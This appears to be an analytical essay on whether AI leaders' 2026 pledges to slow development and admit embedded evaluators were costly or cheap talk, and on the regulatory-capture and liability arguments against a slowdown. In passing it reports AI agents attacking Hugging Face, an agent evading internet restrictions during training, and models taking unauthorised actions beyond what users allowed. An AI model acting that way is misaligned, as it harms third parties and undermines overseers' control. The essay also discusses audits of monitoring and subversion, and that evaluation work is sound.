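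OpenAI added details and qualifications over the following days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* reported that the company wanted assessors to have "editorial independence" and control over their findings. OpenAI also wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing began, and companies to be able to protect sensitive information. Agreeing on scope beforehand fits badly with employee-like access, though it sounds like ordinary good practice. An employee who hears something worrying about another team's project can usually ask about it, while an assessor with a fixed scope may have to negotiate first.

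OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, and had already said in its June report that governments should decide. His essay therefore can't be the reason for OpenAI's support for binding rules.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the paused work was preparing OpenAI's latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Both delays followed the attack on Hugging Face and ended before Altman endorsed pacing. On 3 September, also before his endorsement, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

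OpenAI took two larger steps after the endorsement. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions, and within days OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model after training it.) On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised it to do.

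Altman may have been keeping his word when OpenAI took these steps after 12 September, but the timing alone doesn't show it. Each step had a more immediate cause in an incident or a bad test result, and OpenAI had reacted to the July attack in much the same way before he endorsed anything. Still, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authority is a clear case of letting safety set the pace. A company indifferent to the problem could have released the model with a warning.

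OpenAI has also postponed its planned share offering. The delay is expensive for a company that spends heavily on computing power, but it is weak evidence about pacing unless safety was the reason. Companies also postpone share offerings because of bad news, and OpenAI had plenty of it in the autumn.

In late November OpenAI published data on how its models' perplexity, the measure it had proposed as a common scale for progress, had changed over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called this "an excellent sign". Publishing the data was a smaller act, but it may be more informative, because rivals can learn something from the figures, OpenAI can't take them back, and no incident forced the company to release them.

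### Hassabis and Google

Hassabis said that the direction was right but that "the details need working through". He supported slowing down in general but didn't endorse any particular way of doing it. That's a fair response to a plan whose author had named no thresholds and no agency to set them. But someone could hold that position for years, because nobody can say when the details have been worked through.

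Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for the industry, which critics attack as a form of regulatory capture. Such a body could supply the common definitions needed for pacing, such as what makes one model significantly more capable than another. But making the proposal requires little of Google, and the company doesn't have to slow down while others consider it.

Google doesn't seem to have slowed its releases. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker is a weak source and hostile to Amodei's proposals, so its count needs confirmation from a better source. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as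 saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

None of this breaks a promise, since Hassabis didn't make one. Releases are also an imperfect measure of pace. Google may have trained these models before the September exchange, and four releases in five weeks could be variants of a single design. Outsiders also couldn't tell from release dates whether Google has lengthened its safety testing or delayed its next training run. But the public evidence suggests that Google hasn't slowed down. Kilpatrick's remark also makes it harder for Google to argue that Amodei's main reason for slowing down applies only to Anthropic.

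### Musk, Karpathy and Delangue

Musk's full endorsement was "Dario is right", which on its face covers everything in the essay, including the call for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. He then qualified it heavily, saying that research would hardly slow, although companies could withhold models from release.

That is close to rejecting pacing. If research continues at nearly the same speed, the companies' internal models keep improving while the public waits for access. Withholding a model protects people from those who would misuse it, but it does much less about the danger that worried Amodei most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and a model that its developer never releases can still help build the next one. Musk may only have been predicting what companies would do, rather than saying what they should do. Either way, he agreed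 with Amodei about the danger but expected pacing to do much less about it.

Musk himself suggested that competitors test each other's models. The idea has some merit, because rival companies employ many of the people best able to find a model's faults and have a strong motive to look hard. But they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find. Close inspection would also expose a company's trade secrets to its competitors, a problem that third-party evaluators partly avoid. Musk's proposal would work better for finished models, which a rival can test from outside, than for the training methods that Amodei wants evaluators to see.

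xAI signed the White House Accord at the end of September, as Google did. Signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but press coverage of embedded evaluation in October and November concerned Anthropic and OpenAI. Musk's endorsement has so far cost xAI nothing that outsiders can see. A slowdown might even help the company, if it held back the leaders and gave the others time to catch up.

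Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, and Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, also expressed support. Neither heads a frontier company, so they had no frontier training runs to delay. In October Anthropic said it was in early discussions to make Hugging Face one of its evaluators. This would let the main victim of the July attack inspect one of the companies building such agents.

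### What Anthropic gave its evaluators

The September promise about evaluators is the easiest to test, because Amodei worded it fairly precisely and two companies made it. Amodei promised a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". He also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Gyges (2026) reproduces the wording of the promise in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it.

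Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would be awkward because the field is so small and METR works with both companies.

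Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it confirmed at least part of the unnamed sources' account, acknowledging that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

On 15 October, about a month after the promise, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined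 redactions, which METR may question in public if it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the model itself) remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend and do not affect most safety questions. The third is harder to assess because some safety questions, such as how much of a model's reasoning takes place in text that a monitor can read, could depend on its architecture. An employee studying such a question would presumably expect to know how the model works.

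METR's access is also the exception. Anthropic has created three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is currently checking the claims about chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, in September, but its work is at an early stage and its access is more limited. Amodei promised access for "a team", so one evaluator in the top tier is enough to meet the wording of his promise.

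METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation for its November estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. NPR reports that the estimate prompted calls for new regulation. The finding was awkward for a company that was about to sell its shares to the public while calling for everyone to slow down, so Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish it is some evidence that the right to publish is real.

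Mowshowitz, who publishes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, still thinks that neither company has delivered everything it promised. He called the original commitments excellent but said they had not entirely survived "contact with reality", because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. This is correct for Anthropic but easy to overstate. METR's access excludes details of the architecture that many employees can see, but on the other main points METR and Anthropic both describe an arrangement close to the promise. METR has also said that its report will describe the limits on its access.

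### What OpenAI gave its evaluators

Mowshowitz's criticism is much stronger against OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; conversations mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
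| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the systems that monitor models | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

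These are substantial investigations, and Mowshowitz praised both the choice of assessors and the questions. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, and test saved versions of the model from different points in training. Apollo will examine four claims, including one that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If that claim were false, the public would want to know, and OpenAI might not otherwise have disclosed it.

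The arrangement still isn't what Altman promised. He had promised to match a commitment to ongoing access, but Apollo's and Transluce's projects last weeks or months. OpenAI says it gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

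(*Mother Jones* discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, and its article is openly hostile. On this point, though, it is quoting OpenAI.)

The rules on conversations matter most in practice. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo's published terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

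Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week in August. If Apollo can find the gap in the logs, it can report the shutdown. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. That right has some value because repeated refusals would look bad. But readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, and the engineer might hesitate to speak at all.

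Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The events of July support her argument, because the people at OpenAI who handled a security problem that month did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. Internal messages are a natural place to look for that kind of gap between teams.

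Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* reports similar criticism from Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He reportedly said the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Pravda.ru is a poor source, and much of its article follows NPR's, but Korbak's description fits the published terms. It fits Goodfire best. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

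OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These statements are compatible with the published terms, and OpenAI did not claim in them that assessors have the same access as employees.

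OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes further and treats the reference to the Accord as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. The sentence it quotes doesn't support that, because OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" what it had agreed to. ITPro also mentions a lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI the same week, but the agreements must have been in preparation earlier, because Transluce had already negotiated its terms when it published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* on 13 November.

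Altman's language had softened by then. On the day of the announcement he told a conference that "getting an outside opinion" on safety work would become more important and valuable. That phrase describes OpenAI's programme well. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, which leaves room to keep the larger promise later, but as of November it had not done so.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has taken steps that go beyond evaluators and are harder to check. Its first pause came before Amodei asked anyone else to slow down. At the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pauses, this one followed problems. Anthropic had reported two incidents in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

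The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different, if his account is right. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the key paragraph. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", so it moved pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

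He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead, so his description is fair. The delay could set a company back less than this suggests, for two reasons raised in the comments on StanislavKrym's post.

A commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour and skills. Companies alternate between these stages anyway, so a gap between pretraining runs might be part of the normal cycle, and capabilities could keep improving during it. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a fake delay would be such an egregious deception that somebody inside would probably expose it. This is a reasonable argument against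 the possibility that Anthropic lied outright. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that Anthropic favourably described a delay that was partly convenient, because employees could disagree in good faith about the reasons for the delay.

RogerDearnaley said that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about the same amount in the autumn. He thought Anthropic's conduct was rational for a company that wants everyone to slow down but isn't willing to fall far behind by doing so alone. If he is right about OpenAI, the delay lost Anthropic time against Google and the Chinese developers but little against OpenAI, its closest rival. He also noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which he considered a further sacrifice.

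Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not behave as if Amodei had given up much.

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) likewise lists paused launches among the measures Amodei described. Competitors can sell new models in the meantime, so this pause may well be costing Anthropic more revenue than the pretraining delay. Outsiders can also see whether Anthropic is keeping to the pause.

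The 14-day waiting period is less demanding. For two weeks after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic won't use it for research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. This is consistent with what he says about acting together, since a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind in the way he fears. He called the rule experimental and a small first step, which seems accurate. Careful testing of a new model might take up most of the two weeks anyway, in which case the rule would formalize an existing practice without slowing anything.

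### Which acts cost something, and who can vouch for them

The table groups the main statements and actions by what the leaders gave up or risked, using the types of signal that CSET's researchers applied to AI. It also lists who can confirm each one.

| Statement or act | When (2026) | Kind of signal | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | 28 July | Cheap talk from executives | Anyone |
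| OpenAI's first training pauses | August | Sunk cost | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first training pause | Disclosed around 1 September | Sunk cost | Only Anthropic |
| Agreement from Altman, Hassabis and Musk on pace | September | Cheap talk | Anyone |
| Altman's pledge on evaluators | 12 September | Tying hands | Anyone |
| OpenAI's wider pause | Late September | Sunk cost | Only OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Installment cost | Anyone can see that it is missing; only OpenAI knows the test results |
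| METR's access at Anthropic | From 15 October | Installment cost | Anthropic and METR |
| OpenAI's four assessors | From 16 November | Installment cost | OpenAI and the assessors |
| Anthropic's pause on releases | Disclosed 30 November | Installment cost | Anyone can see the gap; only Anthropic knows the reason |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November to January | Sunk cost | Only Anthropic |
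| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Disclosed 30 November | Installment cost, probably small | Only Anthropic |

As the worked example of a delayed model showed, even an expensive act is weak evidence of a company's commitments if the company would probably have done the same thing anyway. The pauses after incidents are therefore weak evidence of a commitment to pacing. A company whose agents had just broken into someone else's computers would probably stop some of its training, if only on its lawyers' advice, whatever it thought about the speed of the industry.

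Altman's pledge on evaluators is a useful test of tying hands. OpenAI delivered less than he promised, and former employees, safety researchers and reporters said so within days. This embarrassed the company, but the prospect of embarrassment was evidently not enough to make it offer full access from the start. Without the promise, though, OpenAI might have arranged less access, or none.

Anthropic's pretraining delay would be the most informative act in the table if Amodei is right that no incident forced it, but his word is the only public evidence for that. METR is well placed to check, because its staff have had access to Anthropic's internal systems since October and the September promise gave evaluators the job of verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. METR's staff could find out when Anthropic originally planned to start the run, what it used its computers for in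 the meantime, and whether the model's security and alignment had improved by the time pretraining began.

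## The case against an industry-wide slowdown

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, before any law or agreement required it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta think pauses should work roughly this way, with a company that finds a problem stopping to fix it while its competitors carry on. Other opponents of a slowdown object mainly because they suspect that the leading companies would write the rules for their own benefit.

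### Run fast, stop when something is wrong

At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September, where Amodei had spoken earlier that day, Huang said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" and stop when they notice that a product isn't safe. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe* that Huang saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown, and called the choice between speed and safety a false one. According to Mint, he also said a company should stop if it felt that it was itself out of control.

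Huang's position is closer to Amodei's than it sounds, since both men want a company to hold back a model it knows to be unsafe. They disagree about who should decide that a model is unsafe and how fast to go before anyone has noticed a problem. Huang would leave both decisions to the company. The advantage is that a company's engineers know its models better than any regulator does, and a careful company wouldn't have to wait when another company's carelessness caused an accident.

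Huang's rule only works if the company notices the problem. OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but didn't grasp what they meant, so a company in its position that followed the rule in good faith would have kept running.

Huang also has a commercial interest in fast AI development. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI, and he has successfully lobbied the US government to allow some chip sales to China, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). That doesn't make him wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's views because of his business should discount Huang's too.

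Zuckerberg published a fuller version of the market argument on X the same day. He expects trust and alignment to become what most distinguishes companies' models, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. Mint also quotes him as saying that a careless company risks "significant liability". On this view, customers and courts give companies reason to make their models safe without an industry-wide agreement.

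Zuckerberg's example was Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in early September. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta had held it back for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. This is decent evidence that competition doesn't always force a company to release early, but much weaker evidence that companies will delay over dangers their customers can't see. People use Muse directly, so Meta's own users would have been among the first to encounter its faults, which gave Meta a strong reason to fix them.

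Zuckerberg accepted more of Amodei's plan than the headlines suggested. He called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted more of them, and more kinds, though Mathur's account mentions no promise of employee-like access. He also said Meta had committed a significant majority of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. If outsiders could verify this commitment, it would be a form of pacing by one company. But if the majority were, say, 70%, the other 30% would support a great deal of research at a company of Meta's size.

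On 13 September, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote of a slowdown, "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead." Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier, so they set its pace and can slow down whenever they like. He said they also have selfish reasons to do so, because a model that enabled a serious cyberattack would expose its maker to enormous product-liability claims, and customers already avoid models that do things nobody authorised.

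Altman partly agreed. According to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, he wrote within about a day of Sacks's post that companies shouldn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, though they would need Washington's help to coordinate internationally. Google's releases that autumn make it doubtful that there were only two companies at the frontier, and Sacks's advice would be harder to follow with more.

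### When liability works

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will keep buying precautions until the next one costs more than the harm it prevents. Nobody has to tell the company which precautions to buy, and it can use knowledge that regulators lack. For much of the harm AI does today, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, this probably works reasonably well. The customer knows what happened and who sold the agent, and the seller can afford to pay.

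Liability encourages precautions only if the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. In a hypothetical case, a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $2.5 billion of harm on average, so a company that expected to pay for all the harm would buy it. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution would save it only $0.5 billion on average, and the company would do better to take the risk. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 why it takes too little care.

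Anthropic might be unable to pay its victims if it caused a disaster. Amodei guessed that a swarm of agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Hot Air (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, but that value consists mostly of profits that investors expect in future, and many of those would disappear after such a disaster. The $81.3 billion that UA.News says the company raised from its offering is probably a better guide to what victims could collect, though the company plans to spend that money.

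Liability also weakens when victims can't prove who harmed them. If they could prove it only half the time, the precaution in the example would save even a very rich company $1.25 billion on average, still less than it cost. Proof was unusually easy after the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had the records and published an account. A criminal who uses several companies' models, or a model that anybody can download, may leave no evidence that identifies a developer.

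Harm can also fall on people who aren't customers. If customers bore only a fifth of the $500 billion, the fear of losing them would influence the company no more than the bankruptcy limit did. Some customers even want the harm. An agent that obeys a criminal is aligned with its user, so Zuckerberg's argument that people won't use agents that are "misaligned with them" doesn't cover this case. People who aren't customers can sue, which gives the company some reason to protect them, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses and have been reluctant to treat software as a product. Nobody could sue if AI killed everyone, as Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger think it might.

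Lawmakers could partly fix this by requiring companies to carry insurance, because insurers would demand precautions to protect their own money. But insurers can go bankrupt too, so the market argument is strongest for small, visible harms to customers and weakest for the catastrophes that Amodei cites as his reason for slowing down.

Boeing is also a difficult case for defenders of self-regulation. The company had wealthy, expert customers and faced ruinous lawsuits if its aircraft crashed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that pressure to catch up with Airbus still led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max. The example is awkward for Amodei too, because in June he used the Federal Aviation Administration as his model for AI regulation. The agency had certified the 737 Max and let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking.

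George Kurtz, who runs the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, objected to a slowdown for a different reason. He said "the genie's out of the bottle" because models already in circulation are capable of dangerous behaviour (Asianet Newsable, 2026). If he is right, better defences, which CrowdStrike sells, matter whether or not frontier development slows. But that is a reason to do more than slow down, and it doesn't address Amodei's claim that stronger models would make things worse.

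### How a safety rule can protect the companies it governs

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. A rule that raises prices slightly costs each consumer too little to be worth fighting, while the few firms it protects gain enough to lobby hard for it. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use the state to keep new competitors out. His argument is the classic account of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years of regulating the American industry.

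A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. If every AI developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, the expense would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% for a start-up with sales of $100 million. The large company might gain because the expense could force the start-up out of the market.

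The Townhall column contrasts audits with product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore fall more heavily on a company like Anthropic. It criticizes Amodei's September essay for not mentioning liability. Amodei responded in his November essay by defending existing liability law.

Who pays for inspection can matter as much as whether it happens. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which opposes Amodei's programme, draws on the economist Patrick Newman to describe the American meat inspection law of 1906. The big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it got their products back into European markets. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for it, and they won. The Treasury kept paying the inspectors, while smaller competitors now had to meet the federal requirements too. Malone News treats this as a simple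 case of regulatory capture, but a law that protects large firms can also make meat safer.

In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, used bans on Sunday alcohol sales to explain how regulations win support. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers supported them too, because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. In the AI version of this argument, safety researchers are the Baptists and frontier companies are the bootleggers.

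The comparison with bootleggers and Baptists is useful but easy to misuse. The Baptists weren't wrong about drink just because bootleggers supported the ban, and a company's profit from a safety law wouldn't show that AI is safe. The support of bootleggers is a reason to read a law's details closely, because bootleggers care about who sells alcohol rather than how much people drink, which is the Baptists' concern. Amodei is a hard case for the theory because he could be sincerely worried about AI and also stand to profit from regulation.

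### Sacks, Dorsey and Arora

Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, almost a year before Amodei's essay. His best-known phrase, a "DMV for AI", also predates the essay. It refers to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where American drivers queue for their licences. Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes him in August 2026 attacking the idea of an industry standards body, which he said both Amodei and Hassabis were behind. He called the body's independence from government a fig leaf, since it would test and approve models before their release. Sacks predicted that AI models would wait in a similar queue while China pulled ahead, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

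Those two complaints are in tension. A queue for new frontier models mostly delays the leading companies, because they have most of the new models. It would protect them only if they moved through it faster than everyone else, or if smaller companies couldn't afford to join. Both are plausible, because a large company can hire people just to prepare for the tests, but slowness alone doesn't show that a regulator has been captured.

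Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter who now runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits that the leading AI companies negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, as Asianet Newsable reports. He may have been responding to the September essay, in which Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei was presumably reassuring companies that they wouldn't lose out by slowing down together, but if the leaders all keep their advantage, other companies stay behind.

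Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a similar position, according to ynet. He supported embedded evaluators as long as a handful of organisations did not control the oversight, and he wanted countries, companies and universities to share it.

Dorsey's distinction is a good one because an evaluator can report what a company is doing without deciding who gets to compete. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what to do when an evaluator finds a dangerous model. In September Amodei might have left that decision partly to an agreement between companies, but in November he gave it to a government agency. Dorsey should prefer that, provided the companies don't end up running the agency.

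Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, doubts that anyone could guarantee this. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. This overstates the omission, since Amodei asked for a defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. But such a process wouldn't stop officials from hoping for jobs at the companies they regulate, or from depending on those companies' staff to explain the technology.

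Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move", suggesting that it could be both a safety effort and a commercial strategy. He saw little reason for any AI company to slow down alone. He also warned that coordination could lead to fragmented regulation, higher compliance costs and an advantage for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

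That last warning contradicts The American Conservative, which argues that Amodei's rules would help established companies at the expense of newcomers and open models. Each prediction could be right about a different kind of law. A rule that bound only the most capable closed models would give open ones time to catch up, and Townhall puts Meta's open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rule with a lower threshold would also cover open models, and would probably hurt them more because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

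### What a limit does to the leaders' lead

In an August exchange on X, Amodei responded that equating regulation with capture is "an overly simplified picture of the world" and that many people outside Silicon Valley think of regulation as a restraint on corporations. He is right that Stigler's theory doesn't imply that every rule is a product of capture, but this one still could be.

The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that the charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit a pause, because a company that captures its regulator normally wants to keep working while its competitors can't, and a pause would stop its own work too. Another reply to the charge is that limits on frontier models would restrict the leading companies first. A start-up two years behind would have nothing to submit to the agency, whereas Anthropic would need permission for its next model.

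Tabarrok's point is a good answer to anyone who sees a commercial plot behind calls for a complete pause. It helps Amodei less, because he isn't asking for one. Even a pause in development would let companies keep selling their existing models. At Dreamforce, Amodei said that under a theoretical freeze, companies would still be using only 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. He meant that people would lose little by waiting, but a company with a leading model would also have plenty left to sell.

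Whether a limit hurts the leaders depends on its design. The invented example below shows where two companies stand after a year. The leader starts four months ahead of the follower, and each normally makes one month of progress per month.

| Limit | Leader | Follower | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 12 | Still four months |
| Nobody may go beyond the leader's starting point | 4 | 4 | Gone after four months |
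| Both must go at half speed | 10 | 6 | Follower now needs eight months to close it |
| Only the leader must go at half speed | 10 | 12 | Follower overtakes after eight months |

A ceiling on capability removes the leader's whole advantage. A speed limit that halves everyone's pace protects that advantage, because the gap stays the same size and the follower takes twice as long to close it. So the reply that limits bind the leaders first is correct about who has to stop first, but it doesn't show that the leaders lose, since a limit can also preserve their rank.

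Amodei's November proposal contains elements of both designs. His capability thresholds resemble a ceiling until a company meets the safety requirements. The leader would reach each threshold first, and its rivals could catch up while it worked on the requirements. The waiting period is more like a common speed limit if it applies whenever a company's new model is significantly better than its last. If it applied only to models that advanced the industry's frontier, it would slow the leader alone. Lawmakers could specify in one sentence which models must wait, and the choice would have large financial consequences.

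### The share offering as a motive

Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public when Amodei's first essay appeared, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Townhall reported that Anthropic had lost $10 billion to $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, and argued that for companies that had never made an annual profit, a government-maintained barrier was the cheapest advantage available.

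The inference is reasonable but weaker than the timing suggests. Investors would like a law that kept competitors out, but they would be less happy if their own company needed permission to train its next model, and less happy still if it stopped releasing products. Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of Amodei, quotes a warning in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A company trying only to raise its share price would have preferred to omit that warning, although the law requires companies to disclose serious risks.

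More than a month before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, the company told investors in its prospectus that it had chosen to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to improve its protection against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so this is better evidence than an essay that the delay was real. It doesn't show outsiders how much the delay hurt the company. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

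Altman's case weakens the theory a little. The weekend he endorsed pacing, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and that a private company could make decisions that didn't serve its shareholders. A share sale that autumn can't explain why he agreed with Amodei, though he may have had other reasons to wait.

### Telling the motives apart

Sacks proposed a test in September. If the companies slowed down without demanding their preferred regulation in return, they would earn goodwill, and if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic then delayed a model by six weeks without waiting for a law, though it kept asking for one. Sacks replied to Amodei's November essay that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious". He may reasonably think the delay was too short to count, but he hadn't said how long would be enough.

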